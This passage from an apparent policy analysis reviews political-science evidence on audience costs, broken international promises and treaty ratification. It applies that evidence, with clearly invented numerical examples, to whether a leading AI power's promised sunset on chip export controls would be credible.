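Tomz warns that historical cases suffer from strategic selection bias. Leaders who expect severe punishment for backing down will try not to do it, or will not make the threat, so historians mostly observe the retreats that voters tolerated. In a hypothetical set of 100 crises, backing down would lower the leader's approval by 30 points in 50 of them and by 4 points in the other 50. If leaders back down in 2 of the first group and 18 of the second, the average drop in those 20 retreats is 6.6 points, but it would be 17 points if leaders backed down in all 100.

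Opponents' choices also affect which crises historians can study. Takei and colleagues note that an opponent may give way before a crisis starts if the other country has high audience costs. For both reasons, they expect historical research to underestimate audience costs.

Snyder and Borghard knew of this problem. Following a suggestion by the political scientist Kenneth Schultz, they looked at whether the prospect of punishment had shaped leaders' decisions during a crisis, rather than counting the leaders whom voters had punished. A leader who held firm for fear of voters should have left some evidence of that fear. They agree with Schultz that leaders avoid reckless bluffs, but they think leaders do so mainly because bluffing is bad policy. Their approach largely answers the objection, but it cannot account for crises that opponents avoided by conceding early.

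Comparisons across many countries also give the theory only weak support. If elections make threats credible, democracies' threats should succeed more often than those of other states. *The Illusion of Democratic Credibility* (Downes and Sechser, 2012) re-examined the evidence for this and found few successful democratic threats in the data sets researchers used most often. Lists of military disputes are a poor guide to whether threats work, because a dispute can begin with a border clash and no prior threat. Selection affects this comparison too, because any state that gave in to a democracy early would be missing from the list.

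Crisman-Cox and Gibilisco work around the problem by fitting records of disputes to a model in which governments anticipate audience costs. They estimated the costs that would make the actual record most likely, and an audience cost can influence that estimate even if fear of it kept a government from ever backing down. When they raised one country's cost in the model, that country stood firm more often in 78 per cent of the pairings and its opponent conceded more often in 75 per cent.

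Their result supports the idea that audience costs can bind leaders, but not necessarily that voters punish broken promises. In the model, a country pays the cost whenever it de-escalates before its opponent, even if its leader never threatened anything. The same pattern would appear whether the public hates losing or hates broken promises, and Snyder and Borghard criticize this confusion. The model also assumes that governments foresee one another's strategies, and Khrushchev's conduct in 1962 casts some doubt on that. Crisman-Cox and Gibilisco say they cannot compare their estimates with the approval losses in surveys.

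### Outside the questionnaire

Survey experiments avoid selection because the researcher, not the leader, decides who backs down. But the crises they describe are very artificial. The countries have no names, and nothing else competes for the respondent's attention. Trager and Vavreck kept the facts of the story at the top of every page so that respondents would not forget them. In the inequality, such a survey sets v, the chance that voters notice the breach and blame the leader, close to 1. It measures how voters react to a broken promise that has just been described to them.

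Outside a survey, voters have to learn of the breach from someone. Potter and Baum analysed military disputes over 35 years and concluded that democratic voters become aware of foreign-policy blunders only where the media are effective and widely followed and the opposition is robust. Where either is missing, leaders can abandon a threat with little fear of punishment. Even in a country with a free press, voters might not hear that the government had broken a promised sunset on chip controls, because an opposition party that also wants to keep advanced chips from a rival has little reason to publicise the failure to release them.

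Voters may also disapprove of how a president handled one crisis and still re-elect that president. Trager and Vavreck use approval ratings as a proxy for a president's incentives, since approval is closely related to the chance of re-election. But they also cite work by Giacomo Chiozza and Hein Goemans, which found that democratic leaders could not expect to stay in office longer after winning a war than after losing one. Part of the reason may be that leaders avoid wars that would badly damage their standing if they lost. International crises may also have little effect on democratic elections, in which case a quiet extension of an export rule would probably have even less.

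## Do voters punish broken international promises?

Breaking a sunset is more like breaking a trade agreement than backing down from a threat of war. In both cases a government promises to do without a restriction and then keeps or imposes it anyway, usually with some support at home. Political scientists have tested how people react when a government breaks a trade agreement, an arms control treaty or a promise of peace. None appears to have tested a broken promise to lift export controls, or any agreement on AI, so the values of a, v and r for an AI sunset are guesses based on the cases they have tested.

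### A broken trade agreement

Chaudoin (2014), in *Promises or Policies?*, asked whether voters punish a leader for breaking an agreement or only for choosing a policy they dislike. In May and June 2012 he recruited about 3,500 Americans through Mechanical Turk, Amazon's online marketplace for small paid tasks. They read about a fictional US company that made metal brackets and was losing customers to a cheaper European producer. Every respondent learned that the company would lay off workers if imports continued. Most also read one argument against restricting imports, which Chaudoin assigned at random:

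- Restrictions would violate free trade agreements with Europe, which would sue at the World Trade Organization.
- Restrictions would make brackets dearer and cost jobs at construction companies.
- Restrictions would do more harm than good. This was a placebo, with no specific content.

A fourth group read no argument against. In every version the president restricted imports, and respondents said whether they approved.

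In Chaudoin's 2012 working paper, 68.8 per cent of the fourth group, which read no objection, approved. Approval was 58.0 per cent among those who read about the broken agreement, 67.5 per cent after the argument about construction jobs and 64.5 per cent after the placebo. Only the broken agreement made a statistically significant difference. It lowered approval by 10.8 points, though about 4 of those might have followed from any objection, even an empty one.

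Later in the survey, Chaudoin asked whether the government should encourage or discourage international trade, and compared the reactions of people with different answers.

| View of international trade | Approval, no argument against | Approval, agreement broken | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Encourage it | 57.6% | 52.4% | 5.2 points |
| Neither | 73.5% | 59.5% | 14.0 points |
| Discourage it | 95.2% | 88.9% | 6.3 points |

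Chaudoin concludes that a broken agreement matters only to people without a firm view of the policy. His figures support this less strongly than he suggests. Even the 14-point drop among those people narrowly misses the usual threshold for statistical significance. His p-values imply that the gap of about 9 points between that drop and the one among supporters of trade has a margin of error of about 18 points either way, so the three groups may have reacted alike.

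The evidence that policy views matter more than promises is much firmer. Opponents of trade who knew the president had broken an agreement were far more likely to approve than supporters of trade who had heard nothing about an agreement. Views on trade explained about eleven times as much of the variation in approval as the argument a respondent had read, though neither explained much.

In July 2012 Chaudoin ran another survey, in which half the respondents first answered questions that linked trade to unemployment. The president then lost 2.4 points among them for breaking the agreement, and 9.9 points among the rest. This fits Chaudoin's argument, since he wrote the questions to make people more opposed to trade. Oddly, those who answered them were less keen on import restrictions to begin with (65.8 per cent against 70.2), when more opposition to trade should have made them keener.

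Chaudoin also points to Kenya, which in 2005 ratified the treaty that governs the International Criminal Court. When the court pursued six politicians over violence after the 2007 election, 82 per cent of Kenyans polled in the western region of Nyanza said they were happy about it, compared with 44 per cent in the Central region. Kenya had made the same promise on behalf of both regions, and he thinks it highly likely that people judged the case by whether they liked the accused.

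Most voters probably have no firm opinion on chip export controls, which would put them in the group with the largest drop. But Chaudoin set his story in Europe because he feared that imports from China were too politically charged. A chip sunset would obviously benefit China, and voters with no opinion on export controls may quickly form one once they hear that. For those who dislike the idea of selling chips to China, the value of a would be smaller than his 10.8 points suggest, and it could be negative.

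His survey also gives some indication of v, the chance that voters notice the breach and blame the leader. At the end of the questionnaire, which took about ten minutes, only two thirds of those who had read about the broken agreement could pick that argument out of a list of four. If one voter in ten heard about a broken sunset and reacted as Chaudoin's respondents did, the president's approval would fall by about one point.

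### Whether legal form raises the cost

A treaty promising a sunset is harder to obtain than a speech promising one, so it is worth the trouble for followers only if it makes breaking the promise more damaging to the leader. In 2008 Tomz tested whether international law changes what people want their government to do, using an embargo on imports from Burma. Chaudoin reports that respondents who read that the embargo would violate international law were 17 per cent more likely to oppose it. This is encouraging for sunsets, because an embargo resembles a chip control more than an empty military threat does. But Tomz also noted that any extra argument may move opinion, and that a fairer test replaces one argument with another. When Chaudoin made that comparison among people with no view on trade, the broken agreement lowered approval by only 6.3 points more than the placebo, a difference that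 could easily be chance.

Chaudoin then gave each of about 500 people one of three reasons to respect the trade agreements: breaking them would go back on the country's word, provoke European retaliation that hurt the American economy, or be ruled illegal by the World Trade Organization's court. Each reason lowered approval by 10 to 12 points, though the effect of going back on the country's word just missed statistical significance. All three versions mentioned that the restrictions violated trade agreements, so the experiment can't show what legal status adds to a plain promise.

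Bansak (2018), in *Comparative Causal Mediation and Relaxing the Assumption of No Mediator-Outcome Confounding*, tested broken foreign policy commitments and broken legal commitments separately. In August 2015, he gave 1,602 people in the United States a story in which American commandos used an incapacitating gas to capture Islamic State fighters hiding among civilians in Iraq. One group read only this story. A second group also read that using the gas broke an earlier foreign policy commitment by the US government, and a third group also read that it broke an international legal commitment. Bansak chose this gas because its legal status is technical and disputed, so respondents were unlikely to know in advance whether it was banned.

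| Commitment broken | Rise in disapproval of the decision | Rise in share less likely to vote for a senator who supported it |
|---|---|---|
| Informal | 19.5 points | 18.2 points |
| Legal | 32.0 points | 28.1 points |
| Difference | 12.5 points | 9.9 points |

Both differences are too large to be chance, although the true value could be anywhere from about 7 to 18 points for the first and 4 to 16 for the second. They are the best evidence that ratifying a promise could increase a. Respondents also minded the breach even though it helped to capture fighters whom few Americans would have wanted to protect. However, the United States had not made its promise to the Islamic State, whereas a promise to sell chips to China would be made to the rival itself.

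Part of the difference came from moral judgement. Respondents were more likely to call the decision immoral if it broke the law, and disapproval on moral grounds was about 56 per cent greater for the legal commitment than for the informal one. Bansak estimates that this accounts for about half of the 12.5 points, but warns that the separate estimates for each commitment rest on strong assumptions. Extending a licence requirement for data-centre chips is a less obvious cause of moral outrage than using a chemical weapon, so legal form may add less to public disapproval of an extension.

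Legal form would also do little to deter disguised breaches. In the earlier invented example, the government lost 68 and gained 100 by replacing the old chip rule with a new one. Suppose a treaty raised the full public punishment from 60 to about 98, the same proportional increase as in Bansak's experiment. The government would then lose about 80 from the disguised breach, still less than the 100 it gained, so it would go ahead. The treaty would make it easier for voters to deter the government, since v would have to reach only about 0.51, compared with 0.83 without it.

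Bansak's respondents also had no reason to doubt that the gas was illegal, because the story told them it was. A real government would dispute that. *Strategies of Contestation* describes an experiment on alleged violations of rules on torture, trade and chemical weapons. Governments could soften the backlash, but only as far as their own supporters' foreign policy preferences allowed. A president whose supporters wanted chip controls to continue would have a lot of room to soften the backlash.

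Voters also seem to care about how the other side can respond. Retaliation was one of the two reasons with a statistically clear effect in Chaudoin's follow-up. Chilton's *The Laws of War and Public Opinion* found only qualified support for the idea that public opinion makes democracies obey the laws of war, and linked it to the expectation of reciprocity. If the same holds for AI, a follower that can retaliate raises both a and r, while a follower with nothing to withhold gets little help from American voters.

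### Breaking a promise to stay out of a war

In a trade dispute, voters hurt by a broken promise can at least see higher prices. A broken promise of military restraint is a harder test of whether voters punish leaders, because the leader does more against an adversary than he said he would. Extending a chip control past its promised sunset would break a promise in the same way.

The evidence is mixed. In the *Backing Out or Backing In* experiment, presidents lost some support for breaking an international promise, though less than for making an empty threat. Levy, McKoy, Poast and Wallace, who published it in 2015, attribute part of the difference to how the public treats new information in the two situations. In an experiment published in 2017, Quek found a similar penalty for breaking a commitment to peace.

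Takei and Paolino (2022), in *Backing Out but Backing In Audience Costs?*, repeated the experiment by Levy and colleagues in July and August 2021. Respondents again punished a president who abandoned a threat. But a president who entered a war after promising to stay out received as much support as one who had been consistent. Inattention probably doesn't explain this result, since the survey detected the penalty for empty threats. Takei and Paolino suggest either that earlier research overstated the importance of consistency or that voters care about it only at certain times and in certain contexts.

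Either explanation is bad for sunsets. If voters' dislike of inconsistency comes and goes, nobody can know at the time of a promise how strong it will be when the promise falls due. Bansak's finding on an informal commitment suggests that the voter penalty, a, can be large when a government breaks a promise about the means it uses in war. The 2021 replication suggests that a can be close to zero when the promise was to leave an opponent alone. A promise to stop withholding chips from a rival looks more like a promise to leave an opponent alone, though nobody has tested whether voters see it that way.

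### What foreign observers conclude

Followers do not depend only on the leader's own voters, because a broken promise may also damage a country's reputation abroad. That damage is part of r, the harm from the foreign response.

In an experiment by Cebul, Dafoe and Monteiro (2021), Americans read a scenario about the Senkaku/Diaoyu Islands in which China made a threat and promised peace if the United States conceded. Respondents who read that China had broken commitments in a different dispute rated this promise about 0.30 points less credible on a five-point scale. The effect did not clearly depend on how powerful China was. A leading AI power could therefore lose credibility by breaking promises however strong it became, although greater strength might allow it to manage without other states' trust. Takei (2025), in *International Reputation Costs and Assurances*, notes that China had also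 behaved more aggressively in the version where it broke its commitments, so respondents may have been reacting to the aggression.

In May 2024, Takei asked 1,515 American adults to imagine that either China or Japan had announced a massive military build-up in the 2030s. For each country, half the respondents also read that the build-up could count as a breach of an earlier commitment, China's to a "peaceful rise" or Japan's to military restraint. All respondents then rated how likely they would be to believe that country's future commitments.

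Mentioning the broken commitment lowered belief in China's promises by 0.40 on a scale from 1 to 4, and belief in Japan's by 0.16, from 3.07 to 2.91. The drop was larger for China, the rival, and the difference was statistically significant. Other measures changed much less.

| Americans' answers | China, no mention of promise | China, promise broken | Japan, no mention of promise | Japan, promise broken |
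|---|---|---|---|---|
| Likely to believe its future commitments | 31% | 13% | 84% | 79% |
| Trust in its government (1 to 5) | 2.0 | 1.8 | 3.6 | 3.4 |
| Good idea to work with its government (1 to 5) | 3.4 | 3.4 | 4.0 | 3.9 |

Chance could explain both changes in the last row. Americans' already low trust in China's word fell by more than half, but they were as willing as before to work with its government on some international issues. For r, this means a country can lose credibility without losing cooperation. The loss would hurt a leading AI power mainly if it later needed others to accept another promise, such as a second sunset. It would hurt much less if it only wanted them to trade or share warnings about AI incidents.

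Takei's result is weaker because only 17 per cent of the respondents who had read about China's commitment to a peaceful rise answered correctly when he asked whether the story had mentioned it. Some told him they were unsure whether "committed" referred to an earlier promise or to China's current conduct. The estimates were similar when he left out everyone who had answered wrongly, but this reduced the groups who read about China from 754 people to 250.

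Takei expected the rival to suffer more because people tend to attribute a rival's bad behaviour to its character and an ally's to its circumstances. An ally's build-up may also make the observer safer. By this logic, Chinese observers would judge a broken American sunset promise harshly, while America's allies would be more forgiving. But Takei's respondents were bystanders. An allied government that had held back its own companies because of an American promise would be harmed by the breach, and would have less reason to forgive it than an American reading about Japan.

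Its reaction might also fall on the wrong country. *Public responses to foreign protectionism* (Steinberg and Tan 2023) argues, from three survey experiments in China between 2019 and 2021, that protectionism by one country makes the public in the target country less favourable to free trade with all countries. If a broken sunset had the same effect, followers might refuse later bargains even with states that had kept their word. The government that broke the sunset would bear only part of that harm, so only part of it belongs in r.

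Public anger can make retaliation easier. According to *Public Preferences for International Law*, Tingley and Tomz found in 2014 that Americans were more likely to support trade sanctions against countries that violate international environmental law. Accusations of bad faith may matter even when the facts are in dispute. Schweinberger surveyed 4,181 people in the United States and China and concluded that rhetoric accusing China of breaking its trade promises has important effects on attitudes towards trade between the two countries. These respondents were all ordinary citizens, however, and a foreign ministry deciding whether to retaliate against an extended chip control would also have to consider what it could withhold without doing itself too much harm. Most followers have nothing like China's gallium, so for them r would be small however angry their citizens were.

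## Promises that fall due years later and benefit foreign states

In most of these experiments, the same leader makes a promise and breaks it, and respondents read about both within minutes. An AI sunset might fall due ten or more years after the pledge. By then, another leader would probably have to honour it, few voters would remember the pledge, and the restriction might be worth far more to the government than anyone had expected. Many of the people who would benefit from the sunset would also live abroad.

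### The leader who promised has left office

American presidents normally serve eight years at most, so a president who promises a sunset further ahead than that is committing a successor. *Trust and Cooperation Through Agent-specific Punishments* (McGillivray and Smith, 2000) models governments that punish the leader who broke an agreement instead of the whole country. They stop cooperating with that leader and start again with the next one. The Gulf states treated Jordan this way. They cut economic ties after King Hussein refused to enforce sanctions on Iraq. When he died in February 1999, they quickly offered the new regime money and trade, although his son Abdullah seemed to change little in Jordan's policies.

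Punishment of this kind gives voters a practical motive for removing a leader who cheats other countries, because cooperation resumes once he has gone. In McGillivray and Smith's standard example, a country gets 4 in a round if it cheats a partner who cooperates, 3 if both cooperate and 2 if both cheat. If a single act of cheating ended cooperation for good, the country would cooperate only if it valued the next round at least (4 − 3) ÷ (4 − 2), or half, as much as the present one. Now suppose that foreign governments punish only the leader, that voters then replace him, and that holding office is worth W to him in each round. He will cooperate if he values the next round at least

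(4 − 3) ÷ (4 − 3 + W)

as much as the present one. If W is 3, a quarter is enough, so an accountable leader is easier to trust. But a president in a final term has no office to lose. With W at zero the fraction becomes 1, and nobody who discounts the future at all will cooperate.

Voters will remove a leader only if the cooperation they would regain is worth more than the trouble of replacing him. A leading AI power may gain little from cooperating with a small state that buys its chips, so its voters would have little reason to remove a leader who broke a promise to that state.

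This way of punishing also suits a president who wants to extend a restriction just before leaving office. The followers would forgive the country when he left, even though the restriction was still in force. If his successor kept it, people could argue over whether the successor had broken a promise, since he never made one. Voters seem to make such allowances. Croco found in 2011 that the public punishes leaders responsible for a war that goes badly but spares those who were not in charge when it began.

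Foreign observers seem less forgiving, based on two experiments that Renshon, Dafoe and Huth (2018) ran on Americans for *Leader Influence and Reputation Formation in World Politics*. In August 2014, 1,804 people read about a Country A that had either stood firm or backed down in earlier disputes, under its present leader or the previous one. They put the chance that it would stand firm in a new dispute at about 80 per cent if it had done so before, and 35 per cent if it had backed down. Most of that 45-point gap remained when the earlier disputes had taken place under the previous leader. The current leader's record mattered more when he controlled foreign policy. If respondents read that he had complete control, his own past behaviour moved their estimates by 51 points and his predecessor's by 28.

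In February 2015 Renshon and colleagues repeated the test with a detailed story about a confrontation between the United States and Iran. Past behaviour again had a large effect. The leader's own record added only 5 points to that effect when he had little influence and 11 when he had a lot.

A follower can therefore expect other governments to hold a broken American sunset promise against the United States as well as against the president who broke it. But Renshon and colleagues reason that democratic leaders are less constrained in national security than in areas such as monetary policy, so observers should judge them more personally there. Export controls are a national security matter, so a promise that rests on one president's discretion would lose more credibility when that president left than a similar promise in a more constrained area.

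### New information as an excuse

A successor can say that circumstances have changed. Levendusky and Horowitz found in 2012 that voters punish a president less for failing to carry out a threat if he explains that he has received new information. In *Backing Out or Backing In*, Levy and colleagues found that the same excuse helped a president who abandoned a threat more than one who entered a conflict after promising to stay out. Extending a restriction past its promised sunset is more like entering the conflict, so the excuse might work less well there. But when Takei and Paolino repeated the experiment in 2021, they found no penalty for entering the conflict, which would mean that a successor faces little punishment for breaking a sunset even without an excuse.

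Appeals to the national interest may also work. In *Is There a Trump Effect* (2019), respondents punished presidents for empty threats whatever party they supported, but punished them less if the president said that backing down was in America's interest. Trager and Vavreck had tested a similar excuse, combined with a promise of diplomacy, and it had not helped. A successor who extends a chip control has an easier case to make than these presidents, because he is actually keeping an advantage.

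Over a decade, AI development will surely produce a model, accident or foreign advance that nobody foresaw when the president made the pledge, and some of these events would be good reasons to keep the restriction. Voters and followers would struggle to tell good reasons from pretexts, particularly if the government said its evidence was secret. A pledge that listed the events that could justify an extension would leave less room for pretexts, but its drafters would have to guess what AI will be able to do.

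### When foreigners gain and voters do not notice

The leading state gets the followers' consent from the start, so its voters take that consent for granted by the time the promised sunset falls due. They then see their government giving chips to foreigners and getting nothing new in return.

Patell and Guest propose that the United States reassure its adversaries, and they answer a similar complaint. They argue that reassurance serves American interests by making war less likely, and that Washington at times arranged its nuclear forces in the Cold War for stability rather than victory. A president could defend a sunset in the same way, as something the United States agreed to in return for the restrictions that other states accepted. But this defence gets harder as the gap between the benefit and the sunset grows.

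If voters accept the argument, the punishment for breaking the pledge, a, stays positive. If they see only a gift to a rival, a may be zero or negative, which is what Patell and Guest suspect of promises to adversaries. The punishment probably also depends on which foreigners would gain. Voters who would applaud a president for withholding chips from China might not care whether Brazil or Malaysia got them. A government could therefore lift the restriction for friendly buyers, keep it for China and claim to have honoured most of its promise.

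The value of a is most likely to be positive if voters want other countries to believe their government. In the experiment by Levy and colleagues, worry about the credibility of future American promises did much to explain why respondents punished both kinds of inconsistency, while doubts about the president's competence had a smaller and less regular effect. Voters could have that worry even if they disliked the country that received the promise.

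Voters would first have to notice the breach. In the first experiment by Renshon and colleagues, 82 per cent of respondents correctly recalled all four facts that the researchers had varied, but they had read them minutes earlier and could earn a bonus for remembering. At the end of a 12-year pledge, every voter under 30 would have been too young to vote when the president made it. So v would be far below its level in any survey, even if the government did not try to disguise the breach.

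### Power shifts and type shifts

In an appendix, Patell and Guest analyze the power shift and type shift problems for a promise never to use a decisive lead in AI against rivals. Such a promise is harder to keep than a promised sunset.

In Patell and Guest's model, a government can be restrained or aggressive, and it makes a public pledge that carries a penalty m if broken. An aggressive government keeps the pledge only if m is at least as large as V, its gain from breaking it. In a power shift, V grows as AI improves. Meanwhile m may fall, since governments usually hold each other to account through repeated dealings, and a state that no longer needs the others can ignore them. Patell and Guest still put audience costs above zero, because a country that wrecked its reputation would have to rule over hostile states when it could have used AI to outgrow them peacefully.

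The type shift problem concerns the chance, p, that a restrained government turns aggressive before its promise falls due. A rival can start a war now and lose c, or wait and risk losing a larger amount, L, if the government does turn. It will wait only if p is no greater than c ÷ L. If the rival would lose 20 from war and 100 from domination, it will tolerate a chance of up to 20 per cent.

A follower considering a sunset can accept more risk. Suppose that, compared with refusing the bargain, it would gain 30 if the promise is kept and lose 20 if the promise is broken. It should accept the bargain if the chance of a breach is at most 30 ÷ (30 + 20), or 60 per cent. A new government might also be friendlier than the old one, as when Trump approved sales of Nvidia's H200 chips to China in late 2025.

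A follower with doubts about future presidents should ask for a penalty that grows along with the value of the restriction.

For the case they study, Patell and Guest suggest that the United States could house some of its AI chips in a country over which it has little control and use them remotely. The host could then seize or destroy the chips if the United States broke its promise. The same arrangement could secure a sunset, with the leader adding newer chips every year as the restriction became more valuable. They concede that schemes like this lie far outside normal national security policy. A government willing to give a follower that much power over its chips might find it simpler to lift the controls.

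### A twelve-year pledge in numbers

The earlier chip example, with invented figures, shows how these causes combine. A president promises to end a control after 12 years and stays in office for eight of them. If voters noticed an open refusal to end it, they would inflict a punishment of 60 on that president but only 30 on a successor, who could say he never made the promise. The chance that voters notice and blame the leader starts at 0.9 and falls by a tenth of its value each year. The control is worth 40 to the government at the start, and its value grows by 8 per cent a year. The legal burden, the pressure from firms and the foreign response stay constant at 25, 20 and 20, a total of 65.

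| Sunset due after | v | a | v·a | Total cost of open refusal | B | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 years | 0.59 | 60 | 35 | 100 | 54 | Promise kept |
| 8 years (successor has just taken over) | 0.39 | 30 | 12 | 77 | 74 | Promise barely kept |
| 12 years | 0.25 | 30 | 8 | 73 | 101 | Promise broken |

The 12-year promise fails only if the control becomes more valuable and either the president changes or voters' attention fades. If the control's value rose to 101 but the president stayed and voters kept paying attention, refusing to lift it would cost 119, so the government would lift it. A change of president would reduce the cost of refusal to 92, and fading attention would reduce it to 80, so in either case the government would keep the control. If both happened but the value stayed at 40, refusal would still cost 73 and the government would lift the control.

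Even if every voter noticed the breach, a successor would face a punishment of 30 from voters and a total cost of 95, which is not enough to make the successor keep the promise. The rest would have to come from the legal burden, the firms or the foreign response.

The government can also disguise the breach as a new rule, which in the earlier example cut v to a third and the legal burden to 10. After four years the government would lose 62 from a disguised breach and would still keep its promise. After eight years it would lose 54, well below the 74 the control is worth, so it would break the promise this way even though it would not gain from refusing openly.

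If voters approved of the breach (a = −30), an open refusal after 12 years would cost the government 57 when few people noticed. A publicity campaign that raised v back to 0.9 would lower the cost to 38, less than the control was worth on the day of the pledge. Followers who doubt that voters would sympathize with them would do better to complain to exporters and officials.

### Keeping the promise alive

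Followers could prevent some of these losses by asking each new president to repeat the pledge. *Reputation for Resolve* finds that new leaders build reputations of their own, separate from those of their predecessors and their states, and that their statements shape what others expect of them in later crises. A president who did so could not later deny having given his word, and a refusal would warn followers while they still had time to reconsider the bargain. But a president who wants to look tough on China gains nothing at home by repeating the pledge.

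A party could carry the promise from one president to the next. Renshon and colleagues list parties among the groups that could have a reputation, but their experiments count everything that outlasts a leader as part of the country, so they can't show how much a party contributes. A successor from the same party would find it awkward to disown the pledge, while one from the other party might campaign on disowning it. Presidents of both parties honoured Carter's promise to hand over the Panama Canal, but Trump abandoned Obama's nuclear deal with Iran. A sunset that leaders of both parties had publicly endorsed would be safer, though only if neither party later expected to win votes by opposing it.

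The leader could also lift the restriction in stages, so that no government has to keep a large promise made long ago. McGillivray and Smith's arithmetic suggests why this helps. If cheating yields 4, cooperation survives as long as each country values the next round at least half as much as the present one. If cheating yields 10 in a single round, the requirement rises to (10 − 3) ÷ (10 − 2), or 0.875. One large concession at the end of 12 years creates such a round. Long gaps between rounds also make cooperation harder to sustain. A government that values next year 90 per cent as much as this year values a round four years away at 66 per cent and one 12 years away at 28 per cent, so it would meet the one-half requirement with rounds every four years but not every 12.

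In the invented example, suppose the government promises to lift a third of the control after four, eight and 12 years, and each term in the inequality is a third as large for each stage. The government keeps the first two stages, as it would have kept a promise due on those dates. By year 12, the successor has carried out part of the promise himself, and voters last heard of it four years earlier. If this restores a to 60 and v to 0.59, the government would lose 33.5 and gain 33.6 by withholding the last third, so the two are nearly equal. Even if the government withheld it, the followers would already have two thirds of what they were promised.

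However, the leading state would have reasons to put the least valuable third first, and the followers might wait until the end for the chips they most want. No stage follows the last one, so the followers have less cooperation left to withdraw if the government reneges on it. A small stage is also easier to skip quietly than a large one.

Foreign governments might remember the pledge even if American voters had forgotten it. According to *Domestic Sources of International Reputation*, scholars increasingly agree that reputations exist and attach to both states and leaders. The paper adds that leaders also earn a reputation abroad from their choices at home. Follower states would therefore have some evidence about a new president before his first international dispute.

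Most of this research, including the experiments by Renshon and colleagues, concerns a reputation for resolve, the expectation that a country will stand firm. A government that breaks a sunset promise may damage its reputation for honesty but improve its reputation for resolve, because it has refused to give up an advantage under foreign pressure. An American president who expects to confront China again may care more about looking firm than looking honest.

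## What ratification adds to a promise

Voters may forget a promised sunset or forgive a government that breaks the promise, so followers might ask for it in a treaty that the Senate has approved. Ratification could help them in two ways. It screens governments if only those that mean to keep their word will accept the political difficulty of getting a treaty passed. It constrains them if it adds new penalties for breaking the promise. Martin (2010), in *International Institutions*, relates signalling and commitment to Fearon's sunk costs and tied hands. Screening gives followers information about the government that signed the treaty, but only a constraint can bind whichever government is in office when the sunset falls due.

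### The price of passage

American presidents can usually avoid the Senate's two-thirds vote by making an executive agreement instead of a treaty. In one version, the congressional-executive agreement, simple majorities in both houses authorise the agreement in advance or approve it afterwards. Presidents often use executive agreements, and Obama's administration concluded 524 of them in its first term.

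Martin (2003), in *The President and International Commitments*, argues that a president may choose a treaty over an easier route because the difficulty of passing it signals an intention to comply. She predicts that presidents will choose treaties for the agreements that bring the greatest benefits. A likely reason is that an insincere president gains most from faking a commitment when the benefits are large, so the other side needs stronger proof.

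The earlier example shows when it helps for a treaty to be hard to pass. In that example, consent is worth 50, and the restriction is worth 20 to a sincere government and 100 to an insincere one. Suppose that passing a treaty takes political effort equivalent to a loss of 20 and that breaking the promise brings a loss of 35.

| Costs (all figures invented) | Sincere government | Insincere government |
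|---|---|---|
| Passage 20, breach 0 | Promises and breaks its word: 30 | Promises and breaks its word: 30 |
| Passage 0, breach 35 | Promises and keeps its word: 30 | Promises and breaks its word: 15 |
| Passage 20, breach 35 | Promises and keeps its word: 10 | Makes no promise: 0 (breaking it would give −5) |

It takes both the difficulty of ratifying a treaty and the penalty for breaking it to keep an insincere government out. *The Constraining Power of International Treaties* (Simmons and Hopkins, 2005) suggests that the penalty also makes ratification more difficult, because opponents of a policy fight harder against a treaty when they expect it to bind the government.

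Martin's theory assumes that presidents have foreign governments in mind when they choose the form of an agreement. Swaine, in *Samsons or Methuselahs?*, doubts that those governments usually know which route a president will take before the governments commit themselves. He also finds that senators were often the ones who insisted on a treaty. They did so for SALT II, the 1979 agreement with the Soviet Union on strategic arms, and for the 2002 treaty with Russia on nuclear warheads, although Moscow had also asked for something binding in 2002. A president who gives in to the Senate hasn't volunteered for a difficult test. Followers can still learn something from the vote, because it puts at least two thirds of the senators present on record as supporting the promise.

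### A test at the IMF

Article VIII of the International Monetary Fund's founding treaty is a useful test because it resembles a promised sunset. States that accept it promise to stop restricting payments for imports and other current transactions with foreigners, and they can't formally take the promise back. Between 1967 and 1997, states that had accepted Article VIII restricted these payments in 26 per cent of the yearly records, compared with 76 per cent for other members. In 2000 Beth Simmons found that accepting it made a state up to 27 percentage points less likely to restrict payments, after allowing for economic conditions.

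von Stein (2005), in *Do Treaties Constrain or Screen?*, objected that the states that signed were different to begin with. She compared the problem to testing a drug by letting patients decide whether to take it. The IMF usually encouraged a member to sign only after it had removed most of its restrictions. About four years before signing, the share of future signatories with restrictions fell sharply, from 70 to 31 per cent.

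Her statistical model estimated the decision to sign together with the decision to restrict payments, so that hidden causes of both, such as a government's faith in open markets, would not be counted as effects of the treaty. In her results, signing made a state 13 percentage points less likely to restrict payments in its first year without restrictions, and had almost no effect after that. She concluded that Article VIII works mainly as a screen, because getting into a position to sign is too burdensome for governments that don't intend to comply.

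Simmons and Hopkins replied that a treaty can both screen states and constrain them. Even a sincere government may later be tempted to break its word, and by then it has staked its reputation on the treaty. They added that a state planning to sign may remove its restrictions early to be sure it can comply, in which case the treaty partly caused the early change.

They also criticized von Stein's statistics. One of her variables marked every year after a state had signed, so it identified signatories perfectly, which makes estimates from this kind of model unreliable. When they ran her model without its allowance for hidden causes, the effect in the first year rose only from 9.8 to 13.7 points. Most of the gap between her results and Simmons's therefore came from other choices, such as how each had accounted for the passage of time.

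For their own estimate, Simmons and Hopkins matched signatories with very similar states that had not signed. Of the 66 signatories, between 42 and 47 had good matches, with the same record of restrictions over the previous four years. In the year after signing, signatories were 24.2 percentage points less likely to restrict payments, though the true figure could be from about 4 to 43. Matching can't rule out hidden differences, which were von Stein's main concern, but the pairs were alike in their openness to foreign capital and membership of the world trade system, which makes a large hidden difference in political will less likely.

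The evidence suggests some constraint soon after signing, since even von Stein's model shows one. It is much less informative about a promise due in ten years. A later study of Article VIII, which T. Camber Warren co-wrote, found that changes in the governing party's political orientation, in either direction, affected whether countries complied. This finding offers little reassurance to followers who worry about the next president.

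The IMF's practice suggests a better way to screen governments than a Senate vote. The IMF asked for the policy change before the agreement was signed, which was hardest for governments that wanted to keep their restrictions. Followers in an AI bargain could similarly ask a leading power to lift some of its chip controls before they accept limits of their own. A government that intended to keep the controls would find that harder than speaking in favour of a treaty.

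### How long American treaties last

*Giving the Treaty a Purpose* (Nyarko 2019) compares how long treaties and executive agreements last. It covers 7,966 agreements that the United States concluded between 1982 and 2012, and counts an agreement as ended when it drops off the State Department's annual list of treaties in force. Using survival analysis, Nyarko found that treaties lasted significantly longer than executive agreements, even after controlling for the president in office, the subject, the partner country and whether one party controlled both the White House and Congress.

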